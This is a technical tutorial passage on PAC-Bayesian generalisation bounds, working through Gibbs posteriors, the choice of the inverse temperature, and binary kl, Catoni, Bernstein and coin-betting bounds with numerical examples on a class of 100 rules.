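### A worked example with 100 rules

Take 100 rules with a uniform prior, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05. One rule has a training error of 0.10, nine have 0.12, and the other ninety have 0.50. At λ = 100,

Z = ( e^(−10) + 9e^(−12) + 90e^(−50) ) / 100 = 1.007 × 10^(−6),

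so −(1/λ) ln Z is 0.138. Adding 0.0125 for λ/(8n) and 0.030 for ln(1/δ)/λ gives a bound of 0.181. The table repeats this calculation for other values of λ. The KL column uses KL(ρ_λ‖π) = −λ E r − ln Z, where E r is the mean training error under ρ_λ. The last column gives the bound for the same posterior when the λ in the bound is 250, whatever λ the weights use.

| λ in the weights | Weight on the best rule | Weight on the nine at 0.12 | Weight on the ninety at 0.50 | Mean training error | KL | Bound with the same λ | Bound with λ = 250 |
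|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0% | 73.6% | 16.5% | 0.181 | 1.50 | 0.631 | 0.230 |
| 30 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.01% | 0.117 | 2.32 | 0.298 | 0.169 |
| 100 | 45.1% | 54.9% | under 0.01% | 0.111 | 2.71 | 0.181 | 0.165 |
| 250 | 94.3% | 5.7% | under 0.01% | 0.101 | 4.26 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| 1000 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.100 | 4.61 | 0.233 | 0.162 |

By λ = 30 the posterior puts almost no weight on the ninety bad rules. Its KL divergence of 2.32 is close to ln 10 = 2.30, the value for an equal mixture of ten of the 100 rules. Larger values of λ shift the weight to the single best rule, and the KL divergence rises to ln 100 = 4.61. Moving from an equal mixture of the ten to the single best rule adds 2.3 to the KL divergence but lowers the training error by only 0.018, from 0.118 to 0.100. If those two posteriors were the only choices, the single rule would give the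 smaller bound only for λ above 128.

At λ = 100, the Gibbs posterior gives a bound of 0.181, compared with 0.189 for putting all the weight on the best rule and 0.183 for an equal mixture of the ten. The gap of 0.008 between the single rule and the Gibbs posterior is ln(1/0.451)/100, in agreement with the formula for substitutes.

This advantage is 0.059 at λ = 30 but only 0.0002 at λ = 250, which is close to where the bound is lowest, so a learner with a good λ gains almost nothing from averaging in this example. Averaging would matter more if the good rules were tied. If all ten had a training error of 0.10, the best bound for a single rule would still be 0.162, while an equal mixture of the ten would have a bound of 0.151.

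The bad rules barely affect the bound when λ is large. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) finds that such bounds are sensitive to how much prior probability lies near the lowest achievable risk, but not to how the rest is spread over high risks. In this example, lowering the error of the ninety bad rules from 0.50 to 0.30 would leave the bound at λ = 100 unchanged to eight decimal places.

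The last column of the table separates the two roles of λ, which sets the weights and also appears in the bound. The two values can differ. Because the bound holds for every posterior, the learner may choose the λ in the weights after seeing the data, as long as the λ in the bound was fixed beforehand. The posterior with λ = 30 in its weights has a bound of 0.298 when the bound also uses λ = 30, and 0.169 when the bound uses λ = 250. The higher value comes mostly from a poor choice of λ in the bound, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the predictor.

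### The prior and the best rule as limits

As λ falls to zero, the weights approach the prior and −(1/λ) ln Z tends to the prior's mean training error, 0.462. The bound with the same λ goes to infinity because it contains ln(1/δ)/λ. If the bound uses λ = 155 instead, its value for the prior is 0.501, which is what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a randomised predictor chosen without the data.

As λ tends to infinity, all the weight goes to the rules with the lowest empirical risk, shared in proportion to their prior probabilities. If only one rule attains the minimum, this is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the lowest training error. The KL divergence then approaches a finite limit if the class is finite (ln 100 in the example), but grows without limit if the class is continuous, because the single best rule has prior probability zero.

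The term λ/(8n) also becomes a problem as λ grows. It rises from 1/8 at λ = n to 1 at λ = 8n, where the bound is vacuous for any data. According to *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* (2025), most bounds for Gibbs posteriors become vacuous once λ exceeds n, although the predictors still generalise on easy data. Any bound that explains this must depend on the data or their distribution.

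### What it costs to choose λ from the data

Suppose a learner computes the column of bounds with matching λ and reports the smallest, 0.161. Each of the five bounds fails on at most 5% of samples, but they may fail on different samples because the random quantity W in the proof depends on λ. By the union bound, at least one of them may therefore fail on up to 25% of samples, and reporting the smallest value tends to select a bound that is too low, as when picking the best of several classifiers.

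*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) points out this mistake in two published proofs for sub-Gaussian losses, one by Guedj and Pujol and one by Hellström and Durisi. Both proofs optimised λ after the fact without accounting for that choice in the bound. Hellström and Durisi later corrected theirs with a different argument.

As before, the remedy is to fix a list of m candidates in advance, which adds a ln m term to the bound. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) calls this procedure relatively standard. The resulting bounds for the 100 rules are as follows.

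| Values of λ allowed | Number | Added to the complexity term | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 only | 1 | 0 | 0.161 |
| The five in the table above | 5 | 1.61 | 0.168 |
| Powers of 2 from 1 to 512 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.170 |
| Powers of e from 1 to 403 | 7 | 1.95 | 0.174 |
| Every whole number from 1 to 1000 | 1000 | 6.91 | 0.185 |

The powers of e give a looser bound than the powers of 2, even though the list is shorter, because their nearest values to the optimum are 148 and 403. Listing every whole number is wasteful, since neighbouring values give nearly the same bound. In a geometric grid, each value is a fixed multiple c of the one before. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* notes that such a grid covers an interval from a to b with about ln(b/a)/ln c points. The added term is the logarithm of that number, so it stays small even when the interval is very wide.

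The learner can often narrow the interval before seeing any data, because the formula for the best λ depends on the data only through the KL divergence. In the example, the KL divergence must lie between 0 and ln 100, so the best λ lies between 155 and 247 whatever the training errors are. A learner who fixes λ = 200 gets a bound of 0.162 without a grid. A grid is worth using when the KL divergence is hard to predict. If it could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, the best λ could vary by a factor of 28, and the grid would need about five values, each twice the previous one.

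One can also choose λ by setting a target value for the bound. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* finds that a guarantee of G places the weakest requirement on the prior when λ is about 4nG. This formula applies to rules with no training errors. For the 100 rules, G would instead be the margin above the lowest training error, and a margin of 0.06 gives λ = 240.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues avoid the grid by proving a version of a sharper bound by Catoni that holds for all λ > 0 at once. Their bound adds between 3.5 and 3.8 to the complexity term at n = 1000. The best posterior is still a Gibbs posterior, but its λ depends on the data. For unbounded losses, they divide the possible outcomes instead of the values of λ, which works even when no formula for the best λ exists.

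Alquier points out that for empirical risk minimisation a bad λ worsens only the bound, since the chosen rule is the same for every λ. With a Gibbs posterior that uses the same λ, the choice of λ also affects the predictions. If the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it will probably not give the best predictions.

### When the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule also multiplies a prior by a factor that depends on the data. Suppose each rule h assigns a probability p(y|x, h) to every label y, and let the loss be the log loss, −ln p(y|x, h). Then exp(−n r(h)) is the product of the probabilities that h assigned to the observed labels, which is the likelihood of h. The Gibbs posterior with log loss and λ = n is therefore the Bayesian posterior. A tempered posterior uses λ = αn with α between 0 and 1, which raises the likelihood to the power α and gives the data less influence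 relative to the prior.

Even a Gibbs posterior on the 0-1 loss can be a Bayesian posterior under a model of label noise. If each label disagrees with the true rule with probability η, independently of the others, then one more error multiplies the likelihood of a rule by η/(1 − η), which corresponds to λ = n ln((1 − η)/η).

For 1000 examples and η = 0.10, that gives λ = 2197, about nine times the value of 240 that minimises the basic bound for the 100 rules. The Bayesian posterior weights the best rule more heavily than one with 20 more errors by a factor of 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. At λ = 240, which gives the tempered posterior with α = 0.11, the factor is only about 120. If the noise model is true, a difference of 20 errors is overwhelming evidence. Minimising the PAC-Bayesian bound gives a more cautious weighting because the bound doesn't require any of the rules to be true.

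### Marginal likelihood as a bound

In the Bayesian case, Z is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole gave to the observed labels. Bayesian statisticians use it to choose between models. A model with many parameters can fit the data well, but it spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to the ones that occur.

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, connect this with the bounds. With log loss and λ = n, the minimum derived above becomes

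n E r(h) + KL(ρ‖π) = −ln Z,

where ρ is the Bayesian posterior and E averages over it. If the remaining terms of the bound are the same for all the models, the model with the highest marginal likelihood is the one with the lowest PAC-Bayesian bound. Choosing among L models adds (ln L)/n to the bound. Averaging over them replaces the largest of their marginal likelihoods with the sum, which recovers part of that charge.

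They illustrate this with 15 points from a noisy sine curve and polynomials of degree 1 to 7. The KL divergence rises with every degree. The empirical risk drops sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly after that, so −ln Z is lowest at degree 3. On 1000 test points, the risk tends to increase for degrees above 4.

The log loss has no upper limit, so the basic bound does not cover it. Germain and colleagues handle this either by giving zero prior probability to every rule whose log loss can leave a fixed interval from a to b, or by assuming that the loss is sub-gamma and proving a new bound for that case. The sub-gamma condition allows heavier tails than the sub-Gaussian one.

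Both replies leave a constant gap at λ = n. For losses between a and b, the term that corresponds to λ/(8n) is (b − a)²/8, which does not shrink as n grows. Germain and colleagues use a looser inequality that makes it (b − a)²/2. Under the sub-gamma assumption, the gap is s²/(2(1 − c)), where s² and c describe the spread and the tail of the loss. Taking λ = √n makes the gap tend to zero as n grows, but the Bayesian posterior does not minimise that bound.

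They compared the bounds on a synthetic regression problem with 20 input variables and between 10 and a million examples. The sub-gamma bound was the tightest throughout, with a gap of about 0.14. The bound with λ = √n gave good guarantees only from about 100,000 examples. With the log loss cut off at 1 and 4, the simple bound at λ = n stayed between 5.8 and 6.4, which is useless because the loss is at most 4. The looser inequality accounts for 3.4 of that. The comparison favours the sub-gamma bound, because s² depends on the true regression weights and noise level. These were known because the data were synthetic, but with real data the learner would have to assume a limit on them.

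A later bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues covers losses with a bounded second moment and does not require setting λ in advance. It answers the objection that the log loss is unbounded, as long as one can bound that loss's second moment, but it does not show that λ = n is a good choice.

### Whether λ = n can actually fail

A gap in an upper bound could be an artefact of the proof. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, show that the problem is sometimes real, even for the 0-1 loss. They study the posterior that minimises

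n H(E_ρ r(h)) + c KL(ρ‖π),

where H is the entropy of a coin flip and c is a constant (they write λ for it, but it has the opposite effect to the λ used here). The minimiser is a Gibbs posterior. If q is its mean training error, setting the derivative to zero gives λ = n ln((1 − q)/q)/c. With c = 1, this is the label-noise posterior with the noise level estimated from the data, a method known as empirical Bayes.

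Suppose that some distribution with a KL divergence of at most 10 from the prior has a true risk of 0.10. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with c = 1, the learner's true risk can converge, as the sample grows, to values arbitrarily close to 1 − 2^(−H(0.10)) ≈ 0.278, with H in bits. This is nearly three times the achievable risk.

A counting argument explains the figure. Describing the labels with the good rule takes about nH(0.10) bits, nearly all of them to record which labels are noise. Specifying a rule with prior probability 2^(−nH(0.10)) takes the same number of bits, and there can be 2^(nH(0.10)) such rules. Suppose these rules each have true risk q and make their mistakes independently. Each one fits all n examples with probability (1 − q)^n, so the expected number of perfect fits grows with n whenever q is below 1 − 2^(−H(0.10)). The learner can then fit the labels perfectly with a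 rule that needs no more bits than the good rule and its record of the noise, but has a much higher true risk.

This failure is a worst case over priors and data distributions, and it won't arise in many Bayesian analyses. It also occurs with the full Bayesian posterior, which averages over the noise level instead of estimating it as empirical Bayes does. The remedy is to let c grow with n, but more slowly than n/log n. The posterior's true risk then converges to a value no higher than the true risk of any distribution that has a finite KL divergence from the prior and a true risk below 1/2. Zhu and colleagues do not know whether the same remedy works for the full Bayesian posterior.

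The best c is √(n/(KL + log n)), where KL is computed for the distribution the learner hopes to match. λ then grows like √n up to a logarithmic factor, as it does when the learner minimises the basic bound. Work on the log loss also supports giving the data less weight than the Bayesian posterior does. Alquier cites a proof by Grünwald and Van Ommen that a tempered posterior with a small enough α settles on the best available rule in some settings where the Bayesian posterior never does.

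## Sharper forms of the bound

The basic bound treats every rule as if its loss had the largest possible variance, and it requires the learner to fix λ before seeing the data. Each bound below removes at least one of these weaknesses, and several are much lower for predictors that make few training errors.

### A general recipe

Most of them follow from a theorem that Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand published in 2009. Before seeing the data, choose any convex function D(p, q) to compare an empirical risk p with a true risk q. As Alquier states the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

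D( E_ρ r(h), E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(M/δ) ) / n, with M = E_π E_S exp( n D(r(h), R(h)) ).

The proof is the same as for the basic bound, with n D(r(h), R(h)) in place of λ(R(h) − r(h)), except for one extra step at the end. The Donsker–Varadhan formula bounds the posterior average of D(r(h), R(h)), but the theorem bounds D evaluated at the posterior averages of r(h) and R(h). Because D is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the second quantity is at most the first.

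If D(p, q) = (λ/n)(q − p), then M is at most exp(λ²/(8n)) and the theorem reduces to the basic bound. A better D should rise steeply as q moves above p while keeping M small.

### The binary kl bound

Langford and Seeger's choice, from 2001, was the KL divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities p and q,

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ).

For the 0-1 loss we can calculate M exactly. A rule with true risk R makes k errors on n examples with probability C(n, k) R^k (1 − R)^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient. For that outcome, exp(n kl(k/n‖R)) equals (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) divided by R^k (1 − R)^(n−k). In the product, R cancels, which leaves

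M = Σ_k C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k).

Every rule with a true risk strictly between 0 and 1 therefore contributes the same amount to M, whether that risk is 2% or 50%. Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, is nearly exact at 50% but very loose at 2%.

Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which first appeared in 2004, proves that this sum lies between √n and 2√n for n ≥ 8. The upper limit also holds for any other loss between 0 and 1, since replacing each loss with a coin flip of the same mean can only increase the expectation of a convex function. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ,

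kl( E_ρ r(h) ‖ E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

An older version had ln(2n/δ) in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator. Maurer points out that with 10,000 examples, the failure probability for a given bound falls from 1/100 under that version to less than 1/10,000.

The estimate 2√n is slightly larger than the sum it bounds: at n = 1000 it is 63.2, while the sum is about 40.3. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) uses the exact sum, which lowers the complexity term by 0.45 at this n. The sum is never below √n, so no better estimate of it could remove the logarithm of n altogether. A bound for a single fixed rule does not need the logarithm, but Seldin notes that the proof of this does not combine with the PAC-Bayesian argument.

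The bound limits the Gibbs risk q = E_ρ R(h) only implicitly. If p is the mean training error and b is the right-hand side of the bound, the upper limit on the Gibbs risk is the largest q with kl(p‖q) ≤ b. This value has no general formula, but binary search can find it because kl(p‖q) increases from zero as q goes from p to 1.

The Gibbs posterior with λ = 100 from the example with 100 rules has a mean training error of 0.111 and a KL divergence of 2.71. With n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is 7.14, so b = 0.00985. The binary kl is 0.0065 at q = 0.15 and 0.0284 at q = 0.20, so the limit lies between these two values of q. Repeatedly halving the interval gives a kl of 0.0159 at q = 0.175 and 0.0108 at 0.1625, both above b, then 0.0085 at 0.15625, which is below it. After ten halvings the interval is 0.00005 wide and the limit is 0.160. *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers*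 (2019) uses a root-finding routine for the same purpose.

### Explicit formulas from Pinsker's inequality

Formulas are easier to interpret than a search. We can get them from the slope of the binary kl. The derivative of kl(p‖t) with respect to t is

(t − p) / ( t(1 − t) ).

Since t(1 − t) is at most 1/4, the slope for t > p is at least 4(t − p). Integrating from p to q gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)². Together with the binary kl bound it implies

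E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is McAllester's square-root bound with better constants. The 1999 version had ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 in place of ln(2√n/δ), and 2n − 1 in place of 2n. For the posterior above, the old constants give 0.235 and the new ones 0.181.

Replacing t(1 − t) with 1/4 is wasteful when risks are small. For t between p and q, t(1 − t) is also at most q, so the slope is at least (t − p)/q. Integrating again gives the refined inequality, for p < q,

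kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)² / (2q).

Alquier prints this inequality with ≤ instead of ≥. For p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the left side is 0.037 and the right side is 0.025, so ≤ is wrong. The tutorial's next line uses the correct direction.

If kl(p‖q) ≤ b, the refined inequality implies q − p ≤ √(2qb). This is a quadratic inequality in √q, and solving it gives

q ≤ p + b + √(b² + 2pb) ≤ p + √(2pb) + 2b.

The last expression is a bound that Tolstikhin and Seldin published in 2013. (Alquier derives it by substituting a cruder limit for q under the root, but that would leave a term in b^(3/4) when p = 0. Solving the quadratic avoids the problem.)

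When the training error is zero, the square root in the last expression is zero and the bound becomes 2b. The exact inverse gives a smaller bound. Since kl(0‖q) = −ln(1 − q), it gives q ≤ 1 − e^(−b), which is just below b. Both bounds are of order 1/n as long as the KL divergence stays bounded, while the square-root bound shrinks only like 1/√n.

Suppose the prior weights 100 rules equally, one of them makes no errors on 1000 examples, and the posterior puts all its weight on that rule. The square-root bound is then 0.077, the basic bound with the best λ is 0.062, the explicit formula gives 0.023 and the binary kl gives 0.012. Alquier stresses that this difference matters for neural networks, which often classify their training data perfectly.

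### Catoni's bound

Catoni's bound, from 2007, keeps λ but uses the exact exponential moment. Write a = λ/n. With the 0-1 loss, a rule with true risk R contributes a factor of e^(−a) for each error and 1 for each correct label, so

E_S exp(−λ r(h)) = ( 1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−a)) )^n.

Choose D(p, q) = −ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−a))) − ap. Then M is exactly 1, and the bound has neither a λ/(8n) term nor a ln(2√n) term. For other losses between 0 and 1, M is at most 1. Solving for the Gibbs risk gives, for a λ fixed in advance,

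E_ρ R(h) ≤ Φ⁻¹( E_ρ r(h) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ ), with Φ⁻¹(u) = (1 − e^(−au)) / (1 − e^(−a)).

The name Φ⁻¹ comes from Catoni's notation, in which Φ(q) = −ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−a)))/a.

Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to two coin flips, with g equal to −a for an error and 0 otherwise, shows that, for p ≤ q, kl(p‖q) is the largest value of Catoni's D over all a ≥ 0. The binary kl bound therefore amounts to Catoni's bound with λ chosen after seeing the data, but it adds ln(2√n) to the complexity term, which is 4.15 at n = 1000. The bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund described earlier, which holds for all λ at once, adds 3.5 to 3.8. According to Alquier, no other choice of D seems to improve on the binary kl in expectation, apart from such logarithmic terms.

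### The numbers for 100 rules

The table applies these bounds to the Gibbs posteriors from the earlier example, again with n = 1000 and δ = 0.05. The "refined Pinsker" column uses p + b + √(b² + 2pb). The basic bound and Catoni's bound use λ = 250, regardless of the λ in the weights.

| λ in the weights | Basic, λ = 250 | Square root | Refined Pinsker | Binary kl | Catoni, λ = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
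| 10 | 0.230 | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.235 | 0.219 |
| 30 | 0.169 | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.153 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.149 |
| 250 | 0.161 | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| 1000 | 0.162 | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.152 | 0.145 |

The square-root bound is looser than the basic bound in every row. It does not require a λ, but the extra 4.15 in its complexity term makes it looser than the basic bound with a well-guessed λ. The binary kl bound has the same extra 4.15 but is still tighter than the basic bound in every row except the first, where the training error is highest.

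Catoni's bound is the lowest throughout, but only because λ = 250 was a good guess. If the learner had fixed λ = 30, no posterior would have a Catoni bound below 0.297. A grid of λ values avoids the need for a good guess, with only a small increase in the bound. With the ten powers of 2 from 1 to 512, which add 2.30 to the complexity term, the lowest Catoni bound is 0.148. The lowest basic bound with the same grid is 0.170, and the lowest binary kl bound is 0.152.

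### Why the Gibbs posterior minimises most of these bounds

Every bound in the table depends on the posterior only through its mean training error and its KL divergence from the prior, and increases with both. Any bound of this kind is minimised by a Gibbs posterior.

To see why, take any posterior ρ whose mean training error lies between the smallest in the class and the prior's mean. Some λ > 0 gives a Gibbs posterior ρ_λ with the same mean. The identity from the previous section then simplifies to

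KL(ρ‖π) = KL(ρ_λ‖π) + KL(ρ‖ρ_λ).

Replacing ρ with ρ_λ therefore leaves the mean training error unchanged and lowers the KL divergence, unless the two distributions are the same. If the mean training error under ρ is above that under the prior, the prior is a better choice, since it has lower mean training error and zero KL divergence. If the mean training error under ρ equals the smallest training error of any predictor, the best posterior is the limit of ρ_λ as λ grows.

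So the bounds differ only in which λ they favour. For the binary kl, setting the derivative to zero gives

λ = n ln( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ),

where q is the value of the bound. In the example this is about 480, roughly twice the λ that suits the basic bound. The binary kl takes into account that rules with 10% errors have a loss variance of 0.09 rather than 0.25, so it supports a sharper weighting.

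### Finding the posterior and λ together

The condition on λ is circular because p and q depend on λ. The binary kl bound is also not convex in ρ, so it is awkward to minimise directly. *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound* (Thiemann, Igel and colleagues, 2016) replaces it with a slightly looser bound that is easier to minimise.

They start from q − p ≤ √(2qb) and use the fact that, for any c > 0, √(2qb) ≤ cq/2 + b/c. Collecting the terms in q and setting c = λ/n gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all λ between 0 and 2n at once,

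E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) / (1 − λ/(2n)) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( λ(1 − λ/(2n)) ).

Their λ is the λ used here divided by n. The learner may choose λ after seeing the data, because the proof introduces λ only in the algebra that follows the probabilistic part. With the best λ, the bound equals the one in the refined Pinsker column of the table.

For fixed λ, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior with that λ. For fixed ρ, the best λ is

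λ = 2n / ( 1 + √( 1 + 2n E_ρ r(h) / (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) ) ).

Alternating these two steps never raises the bound. Starting from λ = 100 in the example, λ moves to 342, then 380, and settles at 381, where the bound is 0.162. The binary kl bound also holds for the resulting posterior, since both bounds follow from the same event, and its value is 0.152. Thiemann and colleagues recommend using the binary kl bound for the final error estimate. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) also alternates between the posterior and λ on a relaxed bound, then puts the result into the original inequality.

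Alternation could in principle stop at a local minimum, because the bound is not convex in ρ and λ jointly. Substituting the Gibbs posterior turns the bound into a function of λ alone. Thiemann and colleagues prove that this function has a single minimum, which alternation finds, if for every λ from √(n ln(2√n/δ)) to n at least one of two conditions holds:

- λ² Var(r) < 2 KL(ρ_λ‖π) + ln(4n/δ²)
- (n − λ) Var(r) < E r(h)

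Both the variance and the mean are over rules drawn from ρ_λ. The conditions fail only if the Gibbs posterior splits its weight between rules with clearly different training errors. In the 100-rule example, λ² Var(r) stays below 2.1 over the whole range and the right side of the first condition is above 14, so alternation reaches the global minimum.

For a uniform prior on a finite class, a simpler sufficient condition is that at most (e²/12) ln(4n/δ²) rules are "mediocre", meaning that their training error is neither close to the best nor far above it. In the example, this limit is 8.8. The nine rules with an error of 0.12 are all mediocre, so the example narrowly fails this test even though the first condition holds.

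Thiemann and colleagues also construct a case where the bound has two minima. It has n = 200, δ = 0.25 and about 2.7 million rules with equal prior weight, one with no training errors and the rest with 10%. At low λ, the 10% rules together outweigh the perfect one because there are so many of them. The bound has a minimum of 0.196 near λ = 99, where the posterior is spread over the 10% rules, and another of 0.195 near λ = 199, where nearly all the weight is on the perfect rule. Alternation can stop at either minimum, and the resulting predictors differ even though the bounds are nearly equal.

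To test whether minimising a bound is a good way to choose λ in practice, they trained many small support vector machines on eight standard data sets. They trained each machine on a few points and validated it on the rest. Weighting the machines by minimising the bound gave predictions about as accurate as those of one large support vector machine tuned by cross-validation, often with much less computation. The function of λ was convex in every case, even where the sufficient conditions failed. This is encouraging evidence for classes of this kind, where the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of the number of machines, but weaker evidence for large networks, where the complexity term may dominate.

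### When the variance of the loss is small

The binary kl bound treats any loss between 0 and 1 as a coin flip with the same mean. A coin flip has the largest variance possible for its mean, so the bound is loose for losses that vary little. Seldin gives the extreme example of a loss that always equals 1/2. Its average on any sample equals its expected value, but the bound still allows an error of order 1/√n.

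Bernstein's inequality brings in the actual variance V(h) of each rule's loss. The basic proof then gives, for fixed λ,

E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + (λ/n) g(λ/n) E_ρ V(h) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ,

where g(x) = (e^x − 1 − x)/x² is close to 1/2 for small x. Setting V = 1/4 recovers approximately the λ/(8n) of the basic bound. The learner does not know V(h), however. Tolstikhin and Seldin's empirical Bernstein bound therefore replaces it with an upper limit based on the sample variance. This uses up part of δ and adds a correction of order KL/n.

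Whether the approach is worthwhile depends on that correction. The table below compares the simplest versions for n = 1000 and a learner who picks one of 100 rules, giving each rule a hundredth of δ = 0.05. Versions for general posteriors have additional terms.

| Loss of the chosen rule | Mean | Variance | Binary kl | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
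| 0, 1/2 or 1, with frequencies 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.561 | 0.548 |
| Continuous, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0025 | 0.461 | 0.426 |

For the 0-1 loss, the variance is R(1 − R), which the binary kl bound already takes into account, so estimating it separately only loosens the bound. At a mean loss of 0.40, the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than the kl bound when the standard deviation is below about 0.32, whereas a 0-1 loss with that mean has a standard deviation of 0.49.

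The split-kl inequality, which Seldin describes, is a better option for losses with only a few values. It is obtained by writing the loss as a sum of yes-or-no components and applying the binary kl to each. In the middle row, one component records whether the loss is at least 1/2 and the other whether it is 1. Their means are 0.9 and 0.1, far from 1/2, so the binary kl is tight for both. The resulting bound is 0.539, lower than either figure in the table.

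Bounds that involve the variance generally do not have the Gibbs posterior as their minimiser. The "unexpected Bernstein" inequality, also in Seldin's book, shows what replaces it. It uses the average squared loss s(h) on the sample, so no separate estimate of the variance is necessary. For a fixed λ < n, the usual proof gives

For losses in [0, 1], a prior π chosen independently of the sample, and a fixed λ in (0, n), with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies E_ρ R(h) ≤ E_ρ r(h) + (nψ/λ) E_ρ s(h) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ, where r(h) and s(h) are the mean loss and mean squared loss of h on the n independent sample points, R(h) is its expected loss, and ψ = −λ/n − ln(1 − λ/n).

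The minimiser weights each rule by π(h) exp(−λ r(h) − nψ s(h)). It gives more weight to the rule with steadier losses when two rules have the same prior weight and average loss. With the 0-1 loss, s(h) = r(h), and the weights are again those of a Gibbs posterior, with a somewhat higher inverse temperature.

### Betting and other divergences

If we don't know in advance whether the binary kl or the empirical Bernstein bound will be lower, we can compute both, but we must split δ between them. *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (Jang, Jun and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound that implies both, so no split is needed.

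Their argument imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on the losses of a rule h. If μ is the supposed true risk and the gambler always stakes the same fraction β of current wealth, the wealth after n examples is

Π_i ( 1 + β(ℓ_i(h) − μ) ).

If μ is the real true risk, the game is fair and the expected wealth remains 1. By Ville's inequality, the gambler is then unlikely ever to become rich. A value of μ at which some β would have made a fortune is therefore implausible. Nobody has to place the bets, because the proof needs only the existence of a betting strategy that does nearly as well as the best fixed β in hindsight. The bound is, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all n at once,

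E_ρ [ max over β of Σ_i ln( 1 + β(ℓ_i(h) − R(h)) ) ] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(c√n/δ),

where c is a constant and β ranges over the values that keep the wealth non-negative.

For the 0-1 loss, the maximum is exactly n kl(r(h)‖R(h)), so the main gains come with other losses. For those, the best β adapts to how much the losses vary, without a separate variance estimate. The bound is harder to compute, because the limit on the Gibbs risk is the solution of an optimisation problem over the unknown risks of all the rules, which can be solved efficiently only in some cases. Jang and colleagues point out that the Gibbs posterior may be suboptimal for this bound, and leave the form of the best posterior open.

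All these improvements change how the bound compares the two risks but keep the KL divergence as the complexity term. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Kuzborskij, Jun and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a new divergence and proves high-probability bounds that are strictly tighter than a KL bound. Many earlier bounds also used other divergences, such as the χ² divergence for heavy-tailed losses, but none was known to be strictly tighter.

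## What the complexity term measures for exponential weights

The complexity term in most of the bounds so far is the KL divergence, which for a Gibbs posterior is −ln Z − λ E r, where E r is the posterior's mean training error. The partition function Z, the prior average of exp(−λ r(h)), depends only on how the prior distributes probability over values of the training error. Two classes with the same distribution have the same KL divergence, even if one has ten parameters and the other ten million.

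### Prior mass at low error

Write π{r ≤ ε} for the prior probability of all rules with training error at most ε. Each of these rules contributes at least exp(−λε) to the average, so Z is at least exp(−λε) π{r ≤ ε}. Taking logarithms gives

−ln Z ≤ λε + ln( 1/π{r ≤ ε} ).

This holds for every ε, so we can use the ε that gives the smallest value. For the 100 rules at λ = 100, ε = 0.10 gives 10 + ln 100 = 14.61, and ε = 0.12 gives 12 + ln 10 = 14.30. The exact value is 13.81.

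Conversely, the rules with training error above ε add at most exp(−λε) to Z, so Z ≤ π{r ≤ ε} + exp(−λε). When λ is large, −ln Z can therefore be small only if the prior gives substantial mass to rules with low error.

With the 0-1 loss, the KL divergence can stay bounded as λ grows, even in a continuous class, because a region of parameters often shares the lowest training error. If that region has prior mass p, the KL divergence is at most ln(1/p) for every λ. For the threshold rules on the interval from −1 to 1, if every threshold in an interval of length 0.02 fits the data perfectly, the KL divergence is at most ln 100. *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures* shows that p is positive for classifiers with an adjustable bias if some parameter setting classifies every training example correctly and the prior density is positive everywhere. Small changes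 to that setting leave every label correct, so the region has positive volume.

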